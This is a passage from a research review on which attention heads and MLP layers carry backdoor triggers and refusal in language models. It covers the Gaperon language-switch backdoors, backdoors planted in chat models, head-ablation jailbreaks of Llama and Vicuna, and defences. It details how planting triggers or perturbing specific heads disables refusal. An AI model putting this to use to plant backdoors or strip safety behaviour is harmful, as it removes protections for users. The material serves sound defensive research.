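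Another test is to compare the chosen heads with random ones, though a poorly chosen control can hide a real effect. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B and destroyed 97.1% of the model's advantage on repeated text. Ablating a control group from the same layers destroyed 90.5%, but 222 of its heads were also in the original group, so this is weak evidence that almost any large group matters. A control of the same size with no heads from the original group destroyed only 2.9%, although it didn't match the original group's layers.

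A control should also damage the model about as much as removing the suspected heads does. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, harm to the task and change in the model's output. Removing these sets did not reveal the documented backup heads, which ranked above other heads only 40% of the time. A backdoor study could use the same design, comparing the removal of the suspected heads with the removal of others that reduce clean accuracy equally. If the trigger weakens only when the suspected heads are removed, general damage is an unlikely explanation.

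## Which heads carry the trigger signal in backdoored language models?

In the backdoored language model that researchers have mapped in most detail, the trigger signal is spread across multiple attention heads. Many heads in early layers gather the trigger's tokens into one position, and each accounts for at most about 3% of the effect. Some late heads that normally help set the output language also respond to the trigger, and MLP layers account for much of the remaining effect. Ablating these heads can therefore leave the backdoor intact or damage the model's ordinary abilities.

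Most of this evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two backdoors during pretraining. The words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" make a model continue an English text in French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" makes it continue in German. The backdoors are harmless, and their effect is easy to measure because software can identify the language of the output. The main studies of these backdoors come from one group at Inria, so they aren't independent of one another.

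### Late heads that set the output language

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether a trigger uses the heads that already help a model choose its output language. They looked for two sets of heads:

- Trigger heads respond to the real trigger but not to a fake one. The researchers made ten fake Latin triggers for each language and matched the number of tokens in every word.
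- Language heads respond to ordinary text. These prompts had no trigger, and the comparison was between a context in French, German, Italian or Spanish and the same context in English.

The prompts came from 1,000 English web passages, cut off after 20 to 100 words. To find trigger heads, Lasnier and colleagues averaged each head's output over the real-trigger prompts and patched that average into the fake-trigger runs. To find language heads, they patched the average from the foreign-language prompts into the English ones. Averaging removes what is specific to one passage and keeps what the prompts have in common. A head's score was

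$$\Delta=\log p(y\mid\text{head patched})-\log p(y\mid\text{head unpatched})$$

where y is the first token of the correct continuation in the target language.

They then compared the ten highest-scoring heads in each set using the Jaccard index, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either. If two sets of ten share x heads, the index is

$$J=\frac{x}{20-x}$$

Across the three models and two triggers, the two sets of ten heads shared three to six heads (J between 0.18 and 0.43). In the 8B model, the French sets shared five heads and the German sets shared six. Two random sets of ten from that model's 1,024 heads would share only about 0.1 heads on average.

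The shared heads also produce similar outputs in both situations. In each model, Lasnier and colleagues compared the most prominent shared head's average output after a trigger with its average output in ordinary text of the same language. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. The attack probably didn't create these heads, because Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger in Gaperon, depend on many of the same heads.

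However, random heads are an easy baseline to beat. Both tests score a head by how much it raises the probability of a word in the target language, so a late head that promotes French words should do well in both, whatever activates it. The overlap is good evidence that triggered and ordinary French share part of an output stage, but it provides little evidence about the earlier steps.

The trigger heads are mostly in the upper layers, but the trigger signal forms in much earlier layers. When Lasnier and colleagues patched the whole residual stream one layer at a time, the signal appeared at the trigger's last token within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. In the 24B model, this happened in the first four to seven layers. The German trigger in the 1B model was an exception, because its signal formed at an earlier token and moved to the trigger's last token only around layer 12.

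### Early heads that assemble the trigger

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8B model from input to output. They replaced the embeddings of the trigger's nine tokens with random noise, which stopped the switch to French, and then restored components one at a time, using their values from the run with the trigger intact. They measured the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words, and they report each result as a share of the trigger's full effect.

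The trigger signal reached the prompt's last token, which is also the trigger's last token, in layers 3 to 7. Kulumba and colleagues patched each of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 separately. The strongest head recovered only 2–3% of the effect, and the top ten together recovered about 20–25%. When they shuffled the trigger's nine tokens, every head's effect was close to zero.

In these layers, the last position attended mainly to the later trigger tokens, but the highest average weights were only 0.10 to 0.12. By contrast, the most concentrated heads in backdoored BERT classifiers put 0.89 of their attention on the trigger. Because the 0.10 to 0.12 figures are averages over heads, a few heads may concentrate more, but the patching results show that no single head carries most of the trigger signal.

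Changing the order of the three words usually made little difference, as long as the tokens inside each word stayed in order. Four of the five possible reorderings still worked at least 96% of the time, and the fifth, full reversal, worked 69.8% of the time. After a full shuffle of the tokens, only 12% of prompts favoured French, compared with 98% for the real trigger. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first combine the tokens of each word and then add the words together at the last position.

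They also deleted the keys and values at the trigger's tokens to test in which layers attention to the trigger matters. Deleting them only in the last layers had no effect, so those layers can produce French without attending to the trigger. A late head might still attend strongly to the trigger, but the switch to French would not depend on that attention.

### A signal that language probes miss

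The signal was hard to detect between the early heads and the output. Kulumba and colleagues trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors) at each layer to tell French text from English. The probes identified ordinary French at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and as French only at the very end. The trigger signal was still present in these layers, since replacing the vector at the last position in any of them stopped the switch to French.

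The researchers go further than their evidence when they conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French-English direction. They tried to measure that direction from 30 sentence pairs and found it well defined only in layers 0 to 5, so the layers where the signal is hidden have no stable direction for it to be orthogonal to.

The probes may also have missed any preparation to write French because they learned to recognise the language of the text the model had read. A triggered prompt is English text followed by Latin words, so "English" is a reasonable label for it. The experiment still shows that a defender who monitors middle layers for signs of French would miss this trigger.

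The last layer's MLP turned the signal into French logits and accounted for about 62% of the effect. Attention in layer 17 accounted for another 22% (with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts), but further tests of that layer were inconclusive.

With random noise, the model wrote repeated characters, code fragments or other nonsense in six of the ten cases the researchers inspected. They repeated the main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger. From layer 7 onwards, the shares of the effect recovered with words and with noise differed by no more than about three percentage points. At layer 3, however, restoring the last position recovered 47% of the effect with words and 1% with noise, so part of the signal may arrive earlier than the main experiment suggests.

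### Do the two Gaperon studies conflict?

One study emphasises heads that the trigger shares with ordinary language, and the other a signal separate from it. The designs differ in several ways:

| | Lasnier and colleagues | Kulumba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 1B, 8B, 24B | 8B |
| Triggers | French and German | French |
| Comparison | Fake Latin trigger | Noise in place of the trigger |
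| Heads patched one by one | All layers | Layers 3 to 6 |
| Patched output | Average over many prompts | Output from the same prompt |
| Measure | Log-probability of one correct token | French logits minus English logits |

Most of the disagreement disappears when the results are ordered by depth. Early heads assemble the trigger in layers 3 to 7 of the 8B model, and the probes miss the signal in layers 17 to 26. The most prominent shared head is in layer 27, two others are in layer 30, and the last MLP acts in layer 31. The signal could therefore travel separately from ordinary French and join it near the output.

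The two papers still conflict on the late heads that stood out for Lasnier and colleagues. Kulumba and colleagues also patched each layer's whole attention output, and apart from layer 17 they report no positive contribution between layers 8 and 30, a range that includes those heads. The scale of measurement may explain the conflict. Lasnier and colleagues report raw changes in log-probability rather than shares of the trigger's full effect. A French token is very unlikely after a fake trigger, so a head could multiply its probability several times and still account for little of the switch. Patching the heads in layers 27 and 30 under both designs would settle this, but neither paper reports such a test.

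### Detecting the trigger without controlling the output

*LLM Forensics* makes the clearest separation between parts that detect a trigger and parts that control the behaviour. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon at three sites: the combined output of the heads in a layer, the output of its MLP, and the residual stream after the layer. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation x as

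$$\hat x=b+\sum_j h_j d_j$$

where b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction and each h is that feature's strength, which is zero for most features.

The detection test compared 5,000 triggered prompts with 10,000 translation examples and 100,000 pretraining documents as controls. The translation examples help exclude features that merely signal a request for French or German. The score was F1, which combines precision and recall. An F1 of 1 means a feature is active at the end of every trigger and nowhere in the controls.

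To measure how much the detectors controlled the language switch, they removed up to ten of the best ones from the sum and let the model continue 100 triggered prompts. They counted a result only if the model still switched language at least half the time when it used the full reconstruction, with nothing removed. They also tried steering by adding one feature's direction to prompts without a trigger. The table shows the best results at layer 15 of the 8B model.

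| Trigger | Site | Best F1 | Largest fall in switching after ablation (points) | Highest switching rate from steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Attention | 1.000 | 2 | 2% |
| French | MLP | 1.000 | 2 | 2% |
| French | Residual stream | 1.000 | 79 | 89% |
| German | Attention | 1.000 | 1 | 0% |
| German | MLP | 1.000 | 4 | 0% |
| German | Residual stream | 1.000 | 92 | 0% |

The figures in a row can come from different autoencoders, but individual autoencoders show the same contrast. One attention autoencoder had a perfect detector of the French trigger, yet ablating its selected features left the model writing French 100% of the time. Ablating the selected features of a residual stream autoencoder with an almost equally good detector cut the French rate from 82% to 3% and left 89% of the continuations in English. General damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for this drop,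 since a badly damaged model would not usually write recognisable English.

German was easy to suppress but nearly impossible to induce. Less than 1% of Gaperon's training text was German, so one added direction may be too weak to make the model write in German.

The comparison between sites is slightly biased against attention heads because an attention autoencoder covers only what the heads in one layer add, whereas the residual stream contains everything written so far. According to Kulumba and colleagues, the trigger signal is already in the residual stream by layer 7. Removing it from the heads' output at layer 15 would leave that earlier signal in place. The researchers compared all three sites in the 8B model only at layers 15 and 26, so they didn't test the heads that assemble the trigger. Their results show that a trigger can be identified perfectly from attention output in a layer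 where that output has almost no control, but they don't rule out control by heads in other layers.

Gradients can be misleading here too. In the residual stream after the last layer, the three candidate features for the French trigger ranked in the top 20 by gradient-based attribution on 68% to 92% of prompts. Yet ablating all three did not lower the French rate, which was 71% before and 77% after. The output language was largely determined by that point, and the features probably reflected it.

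The researchers also trained autoencoders on text with the trigger removed, to imitate a defender who doesn't know the trigger. At layer 26, ablating residual stream features reduced the French rate from 75% to 39% and the German rate from 92% to 39%. But they chose the features by comparing triggered prompts with controls, which such a defender could not do.

### The part played by MLP layers

The last MLP accounts for a large share of the effect in Gaperon, so heads may not be the main place to look. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, reached that conclusion for GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. They fine-tuned it to write toxic text after a three-word phrase such as "albert and james", then replaced the output of one attention block or MLP at a time with its average. They measured attack success as the average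 probability of toxicity that a classifier assigned to the model's output, which was 0.29 before ablation.

| Layer | After ablating attention | After ablating the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Ablating either the MLP or the attention heads in layer 1 made the output incoherent, so those figures are weak evidence about the backdoor. In layers 2, 3, 4 and 6, ablating the MLP weakened the backdoor far more than ablating all 16 heads. Ablations in layers 9 to 24 had no significant effect.

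Attention heads must be involved, because only they can carry the trigger's influence to a later word. In Gaperon, deleting the trigger's keys and values in every layer stopped the switch to French. In GPT-2, several attention layers may be able to carry the signal, in which case ablating one would change little. GPT-2's MLPs may instead recognise the trigger phrase or turn it into a tendency towards toxic words. The GPT-2 backdoor was also weak, and Lamparth and Reuel caution that their findings may not extend to stronger attacks or larger models.

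Their experiments on tiny three-layer models suggest why the heads involved could be hard to find. The backdoors were strongest when the poisoned training updated only the embeddings and the first MLP. The model still needed its attention heads, but the attack could leave their weights unchanged. A defender who compared these weights with a clean model's would find no difference, even in heads that carry the trigger's influence.

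Freezing the MLP in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22 of GPT-2 Medium during poisoned training reduced attack success to between 0.12 and 0.14. However, ablating the MLPs in layers 13, 16 and 22 of the finished backdoored model had little effect. A component can therefore matter while a model learns a backdoor even if the finished backdoor doesn't operate there.

### Ablating heads in chat models

Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attribution*, searched for the heads responsible for backdoored behavior in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned three backdoors into these models: one that mislabels news articles, one that refuses every request after "Current year: 2024", and one that answers harmful requests when the word "SUDO" appears. They averaged each head's output over triggered prompts, patched that average into runs on clean prompts, and ranked the heads by how much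 the patch promoted the backdoored response.

*Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version presented at ICML in 2026, repeats the earlier claim that ablating about 3% of the heads reduced attack success by around 90%. The claim does not hold for all three backdoors. A replication posted on LessWrong, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, lists the original results for the forced-refusal backdoor beside its own results from new prompts.

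| Heads ablated | Qwen2.5, original | Qwen2.5, replication | Llama 2, original | Llama 2, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99.22% | 100% | 99.61% |
| 8 | 87.50% | 82.81% | 99.22% | 98.83% |
| 16 | 82.42% | 84.77% | 98.44% | 98.05% |
| 32 | 90.62% | 74.22% | 69.53% | 65.23% |

Ablating 32 heads in Llama 2, about 3% of the total, reduced attack success by only about 30 points, and even that overstates the effect. The original measure counts only one exact refusal sentence, beginning "I am sorry", but 58 of the 256 replies in the replication began with some variation of "We are sorry". When the replication counted refusals in any wording, attack success after ablation was about 99%. Ablating the heads seems to have changed the wording of the refusals more than how often the model refused.

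This weak result may be due to the ranking method, which tests whether a head is sufficient, whereas ablation tests whether it is necessary. *SafeSeek* (2026) obscures this difference by describing the ranking score as the effect of ablating a head.

Yu and colleagues also summed the average outputs of the top heads into a "backdoor vector". Adding this vector to the residual stream at a single point produced the backdoored response on almost all clean inputs, and subtracting it reduced attack success to as little as 0.39%. The heads' combined output can therefore be enough to produce the behaviour even when the model doesn't depend on those heads.

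Subtracting the vector did not fully restore the models. In the replication, subtracting it at layer 20 of Llama 2 scored best on the exact-sentence measure, but 69.5% of the replies were a slightly different refusal. Subtracting it at layer 11 gave the most good answers, 30.47% of the total, compared with 65.63% for the model without the trigger. That is 46% of normal performance, and the figure for Qwen2.5 was 28%.

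*Backdoor Collapse* reports much larger effects from single heads. Making one head in a sensitive layer spread its attention evenly cut attack success by 38.2% to 60.2%, but the top of that range is for a trigger that the researchers planted as part of their defence. For the attacker's trigger, the drop was 39.8% to 43.2%, whichever head they changed.

Such similar results make it doubtful that particular heads carry the trigger. If a few did, changing them should have a large effect and changing the others almost none. The results may instead reflect the general disruption that spreading attention evenly can cause. The researchers also scaled down keys as well as queries, and groups of heads in Qwen2.5 share their keys, so they changed several heads at once, which could also explain the similarity.

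### Would a harmful backdoor work the same way?

A language switch differs from a harmful backdoor in ways that could change which heads matter. Once Gaperon has written a few French words, ordinary text prediction favours continuing in French, so the trigger may only need to influence the start of the reply. A backdoor that produces harmful answers must also overcome the model's refusal training. Gaperon's developers planted its triggers during pretraining, while the chat-model attacks above used fine-tuning. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors take over existing heads. *LLM Forensics* predicts that the division into features that detect the trigger, carry its signal and produce the output will transfer better than the locations of those features.

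*Backdoor Collapse* includes one test of a harmful backdoor, which an attacker planted through human-feedback training. The trigger "CalatheaOrnata" makes the model answer dangerous requests. The table shows the average drop in attack success across the heads in a layer when the researchers made one head at a time spread its attention evenly.

| Layer | Average fall in attack success |
|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% |
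| 5 | 97.0% |
| 6 | 22.3% |
| 7 | 18.9% |
| 11 | 97.0% |

The researchers counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no common refusal phrase. A nonsense reply would count as a success, so the large drops probably mean that the model began to refuse again. Layer 5 is also about as deep as the layers where Gaperon assembles its trigger. But an average of 97% is possible only if changing almost any head in the layer had nearly the full effect, so the test identifies sensitive layers rather than particular heads. The researchers don't report how the same changes affected harmless requests.

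*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a trigger to a harmful request made the model's internal vectors resemble those for harmless requests. The trigger may therefore work by preventing the model from treating the request as harmful. If so, it would rely on the model's existing ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, much as Gaperon's trigger relies on that model's existing ability to write French.

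The triggers in that study were much less specific than Gaperon's. The model also gave harmful answers when the trigger was replaced with words the attacker had not used in training. Fine-tuning on harmful answers may have weakened refusals in general, in which case part of the behaviour would not depend on heads that recognise a particular word.

### What shared heads mean for pruning

If a backdoor uses heads that ordinary tasks also need, pruning those heads can also harm those tasks. Lasnier and colleagues tested this by ablating the heads shared by the trigger and ordinary language, and compared the effect with that of ablating the same number of random heads. For German, ablating the shared heads made the model worse at predicting German text, both after the trigger and after ordinary German. Pruning them would therefore weaken both the backdoor and the model's German.

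In the 8B and 24B models, the same ablation for French had almost no effect on either the backdoor or the models' ordinary French. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have given the models other routes to French output. Pruning these heads would therefore leave the French backdoor working.

The LessWrong replication found a similar problem in chat models. Ablating the selected heads led to more wrong answers and unnecessary refusals on ordinary requests. In Qwen2.5, this began with only two heads ablated, before ablation had measurably affected the backdoor. These tests set each ablated head's output to zero, which can exaggerate the damage.

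Targets smaller than whole heads may work better. Li and colleagues' defence prunes 0.1% of a model's neurons. Across six models, it reduced attack success by more than 95% in relative terms and kept an average of 97% of normal performance. *LLM Forensics* ablates residual stream features, which are also narrower than heads, and selects ones that are active on triggers but not on translation requests. But its ablation tests used only triggered English prompts, so they don't show whether the model could still write French or German when a user asked.

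## Which heads carry refusal?

Researchers have not found a small group of attention heads that carries refusal in every chat model. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, disturbing a few heads can make the model answer requests it normally refuses, but removing heads often has little effect. Attention seems to contribute most to recognising a harmful request, while much of the computation that turns that recognition into a refusal happens in the MLP layers.

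A jailbreak might stop the model from recognising harm, or it might leave recognition intact and block a later step in refusing. To tell which, an analyst first needs to know what each part of the model does when it refuses.

### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in chat models depends heavily on one direction in the residual stream. At layer l, this refusal direction is the difference between the average vector for harmful prompts and the average for harmless ones:

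$$r^{(l)}=\mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmful}}-\mu^{(l)}_{\text{harmless}}$$

They used the layer whose direction worked best in tests. When they removed that direction from the residual stream, the models largely stopped refusing.

Later research found that refusal can involve several directions. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from whether it will refuse. Harmfulness shows most clearly at the end of the user's instruction, and refusal at the template tokens that follow. Leaving out those template tokens lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 96.0% to 58.9%. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) studies a direction shared by refusals for safety reasons and refusals for lack of knowledge. A head that writes along such a direction may not be responding specifically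 to harm.

### Scoring heads by the effect of ablation

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, looked for safety heads, whose ablation markedly weakens refusal. Their Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships, compares the model's output distribution p on a harmful query q with its distribution p′ after the ablation of head h:

$$\mathrm{Ships}(q,h)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{p'(t)}$$

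The score is zero if the ablation changes nothing and grows as the distributions become more different. Zhou and colleagues reason that an aligned model nearly always refuses a harmful query, so any large shift probably moves it towards compliance. But the score measures only the size of the shift, as this example with invented probabilities shows.

| | Refusal | Compliance | Nonsense | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
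| No ablation | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – |
| Head A ablated | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Head B ablated | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The two heads get the same score, although ablating head B breaks the model instead of making it comply. Interpreting a high score therefore requires reading the model's replies.

For each query, Zhou and colleagues made the top-scoring head spread its attention evenly. With a plain question-and-answer template, average attack success rose from 4% to 64% in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7B, another chat model. Attack success rose from zero to a little over 30% with Llama 2's official template and system prompt.

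A second version of the score looks for heads that matter across a whole set of queries Q. It stacks the final residual stream vectors for all the queries into a matrix and extracts the main patterns with singular value decomposition. If U holds the k leading patterns before ablation and U′ those after it, the score adds up the angles between them:

$$\mathrm{Ships}(Q,h)=\sum_{r=1}^{k}\arccos\sigma_r(U,U')$$

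Each σ is the cosine of one angle, and an angle of zero means that the ablation left a pattern unchanged. The Sahara search uses this score to build a group of up to about five heads. At each step, it adds the head that produces the largest change when combined with those already chosen. The table shows the resulting change in attack success, in percentage points, on two sets of harmful queries.

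| Model and queries | Ablation | One head | Three heads | Five heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Malicious Instruct | Even attention | +63 | +72 | +66 |
| Llama 2, JailbreakBench | Even attention | +58 | +68 | +63 |
| Llama 2, Malicious Instruct | Output near zero | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Llama 2, JailbreakBench | Output near zero | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Vicuna, Malicious Instruct | Even attention | +13 | +9 | +9 |
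| Vicuna, JailbreakBench | Even attention | +24 | +41 | +36 |
| Vicuna, Malicious Instruct | Output near zero | +11 | +10 | +14 |
| Vicuna, JailbreakBench | Output near zero | +16 | +4 | +5 |

Attack success often fell once the group grew beyond three heads, because the models began to write nonsense, which counted as a failed attack.

### Do safety heads extract features?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety heads mainly extract features, that is, they pick out the harmful content of a query. Their evidence is that refusal weakened far more when they spread a head's attention evenly across tokens, which stops it from choosing between them, than when they shrank the head's output.

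The Llama 2 results fit this account poorly. If a head extracted information that refusal needs, removing its output should also weaken refusal, but doing so had almost no effect. Zhou and colleagues suggest that other parts of the model compensate for the loss. Alternatively, spreading attention evenly might disrupt refusal by activating a head that normally attends mostly to an attention sink. The two types of ablation also selected mostly different heads in Llama 2, so the comparison varies both the heads and the type of ablation.

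In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), removing up to 20 supposed safety heads reversed at most one refusal in each of three models, which is another reason for doubt. Zhou and colleagues also measured success loosely. They counted a reply as harmful if it contained no phrase from a list of refusal words and was neither very short nor repetitive, so a fluent but irrelevant answer could qualify.

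Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna come from the same base model, Llama-2-7B, and Zhou and colleagues found considerable overlap between the two models' ten highest-scoring heads. When they put the base model's attention weights back into the chat model, it stayed nearly as safe. Safety training therefore seems to use attention patterns formed during pretraining. The same result suggests that much of what safety training added lies outside the attention heads, probably in the MLPs.

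### Spreading safety over more heads

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, rank heads without ablating them first. They take each head's output O at the last token of a harmful prompt and measure how much of it lies along the refusal direction:

$$s_h=\frac{|O_h\cdot r|}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

They then masked the top heads in two Llama and two Qwen models and had a separate model judge the replies to 50 harmful prompts. Masking a moderate number of heads made harmful replies much more common. In one example, Llama 3 refused a request but answered it after 50 of its 1,024 heads were masked. Several of Llama 2's heads ranked near the top for every prompt, and jailbreak prompts lowered the combined score of its top eight heads.

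Fifty is about 5% of the model's heads, which is more than "a few". The formula also takes an absolute value, so a head that opposes refusal can score as highly as one that supports it. Heads that oppose refusal appear to exist. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified heads in reasoning models that suppress refusal, and ablating 3% of them cut the rate of harmful outputs to below 10%. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), ablating selected heads also made models comply with fewer jailbreaks, mostly without changing their behaviour on harmless prompts.

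To make refusal depend on more heads, Huang and colleagues trained each model with half of its heads switched off at random while it practised refusing 256 harmful instructions. On harmless instructions, all the heads stayed on. The training loss was

$$L=0.2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log\pi_{\text{half}}(y\mid x)\big]+0.8\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[-\log\pi_{\text{all}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

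where y is the original model's own response to instruction x, and π is the probability the model gives that response with half or all of its heads. After this training, masking heads increased harmful replies much more gradually. The models also resisted four automated jailbreak methods far better. The table shows the share of harmful replies before and after training.

| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Adaptive |
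|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 38.0% → 0.7% | 71.0% → 0% | 80.0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Llama 3 | 100% → 0% | 100% → 1.3% | 74.0% → 0% | 100% → 0% |
| Qwen | 100% → 0% | 100% → 2.0% | 81.0% → 0% | 100% → 2.0% |
| Qwen2 | 100% → 0.7% | 100% → 21.0% | 75.0% → 8.0% | 100% → 4.0% |

The models lost little ordinary ability. Across seven benchmarks, the largest drop was 2.5 points, for Llama 2 on the ARC science questions. The refusal rate on harmless prompts that look dangerous rose by 2.0 points in Llama 2 and fell slightly in the other three models.

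The table compares the trained models only with the originals. It does not include models given the same extra training with all their heads active, so some of the improvement may come from more training on refusals rather than from spreading refusal over more heads.

### Heads that jailbreaks suppress

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) studied how heads change when a jailbreak succeeds. They collected pairs of prompts in which the model refused a harmful request but answered a jailbroken version of it. About 10,000 attempts on each model yielded 378 such pairs for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

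They traced the refusal direction back from a middle layer through the value and output matrices of the earlier heads, which let them score how much each head's output supports refusal later on. To compare a head's scores on two kinds of prompt, they measured how far the distributions overlap:

$$\mathrm{OVL}=\int\min\big(p_1(x),p_2(x)\big)\,dx$$

An overlap of 1 means that the distributions are identical, and 0 means that they never coincide. Yin and colleagues kept heads with an overlap below 0.5 between harmful and harmless prompts, then sorted them by their response to jailbreaks:

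- Harmful-salient heads respond much the same to refused and jailbroken requests. Llama 3 has 80 and Llama 2 has 43.
- Adversarially compromised heads support refusal less under a jailbreak. Llama 3 has 21 and Llama 2 has 20, mostly in the first four layers.
- Safety-aligned heads support refusal more under a jailbreak. Llama 3 has 17 and Llama 2 has 19, mostly in layers 5 to 12.

The researchers tested the compromised heads by shifting their outputs away from refusal on ordinary harmful requests, to imitate the effect of a jailbreak. The table shows the resulting attack success rates, including those from a smaller test on a 70-billion-parameter model.

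| Model | No change | Eight compromised heads | All compromised heads | Equal number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 81.6% | 83.7% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 6% | 7% | 98% | – |

In the largest model, attack success passed 95% only after changes to about 40 heads, so the figure of eight does not apply to it.

In the smaller models, shifting a few early heads is enough to stop refusal, even though the harmful request is unchanged. Yin and colleagues call this an ablation, but it adds a signal against refusal instead of removing the heads' output, so it doesn't show that the model needs these heads to refuse. They acknowledge that real jailbreaks may work in other ways. The random heads are a useful but imperfect control, because the size of the shift depended on the head and random heads may have received smaller shifts.

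The study's other main claim is that signs of harmful content persist when a jailbreak succeeds. Average activity along the refusal direction in the middle layers remained at 56% of its normal level in Llama 2 and 72% in Llama 3. Suppressing the safety-aligned heads reduced this remaining activity by only 18% and 14%, so those heads account for a small part of it. The averages also don't distinguish activity that supports refusal from activity that opposes it.

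The activity of the safety-aligned heads may not reflect harmful content. When Yin and colleagues divided each head's score among the prompt's tokens, the words of the harmful request contributed about equally to compromised and safety-aligned heads. The difference came from the words of the jailbreak template, which lowered the scores of the compromised heads and raised those of the safety-aligned heads.

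Their detector gives better evidence that the model still registers harm. It reads internal activations before the model replies and needs no training of its own. On a large set of jailbreak prompts, it identified harmful requests to Gemma-2B with an F1 of 0.976, while the model's own refusals scored 0.270. With Llama 3, however, it wrongly flagged about 58% of harmless prompts that look dangerous.

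### Why the studies choose different heads

The three studies differ on where the important heads are, even within Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues' strongest head is in layer 2, and most of Yin and colleagues' compromised heads are nearby, but Huang and colleagues' top heads are in the middle and upper layers. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), which looked for heads that attend to an empty reasoning section, also found the most influential heads in lower layers.

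Differences in method probably account for much of the disagreement. Ablation can identify an early head that supplies information to later layers. Huang and colleagues' score measures only what a head itself writes along the refusal direction, so it favours heads in layers where that direction has already formed.

### The part played by MLP layers

None of the three studies tested MLPs, which hold 60–70% of a model's parameters according to Yin and colleagues. In their experiment, the MLPs kept running after the heads' outputs shifted, so the heads could have stopped refusal by changing what the MLPs received.

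Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, measured recognition and refusal separately in 18 pairs of models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each pair consisted of a base model and its post-trained version. To measure recognition, they trained a linear probe to tell harmful from harmless prompts using the output of each attention block or MLP. To measure refusal, they converted the residual stream into token logits z and compared a set R of refusal words with a set C of compliance words:

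$$\mathrm{RES}=\log\sum_{t\in R}e^{z_t}-\log\sum_{t\in C}e^{z_t}$$

A component writes refusal if adding its output raises this score more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones.

Attention outputs revealed harmfulness better than MLP outputs in all 36 models, especially in early layers. Post-training did not systematically improve recognition of harmfulness, but it increased the MLPs' contribution to refusal in all 18 model pairs and attention's contribution in 12. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contribution before post-training and 64% afterwards. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that a chat model stays safe when its attention weights are replaced with those of its base model.

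Weng and colleagues also changed the output of early attention blocks, which shifted the final refusal score. Restoring the later MLPs' original outputs cancelled substantially more of that shift than restoring the later attention outputs did. Early heads therefore influence refusal partly through MLPs.

The refusal score favours late components because it treats every intermediate vector as if it were the model's final one. An early component could determine that the model will refuse without yet making refusal words more likely. The evidence that late MLPs produce the wording of a refusal is therefore stronger than the evidence that they determine whether the model refuses.

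An experiment on the refusal direction also suggests that attention blocks and MLPs share a role in refusal. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention blocks and MLPs that assemble this direction in four models. Removing it from the outputs of a set of 28–48% of the earlier components had 88–101% of the effect of removing it from the residual stream. Attention blocks made the largest individual contributions, but MLPs outnumbered them in every set, by nine to two in Phi-4-Mini. In Qwen3-4B, intervening only on the components outside the set still produced an attack success rate of 34.6%, so that model has some redundancy.

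Early MLPs may matter too. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) makes Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refuse selected kinds of request by editing only MLP output weights, most of them in layers 1 to 6 and the final layer. Because the method excludes attention weights, it doesn't show that MLP weights are better to edit than attention weights.

### Is safety located in these heads?

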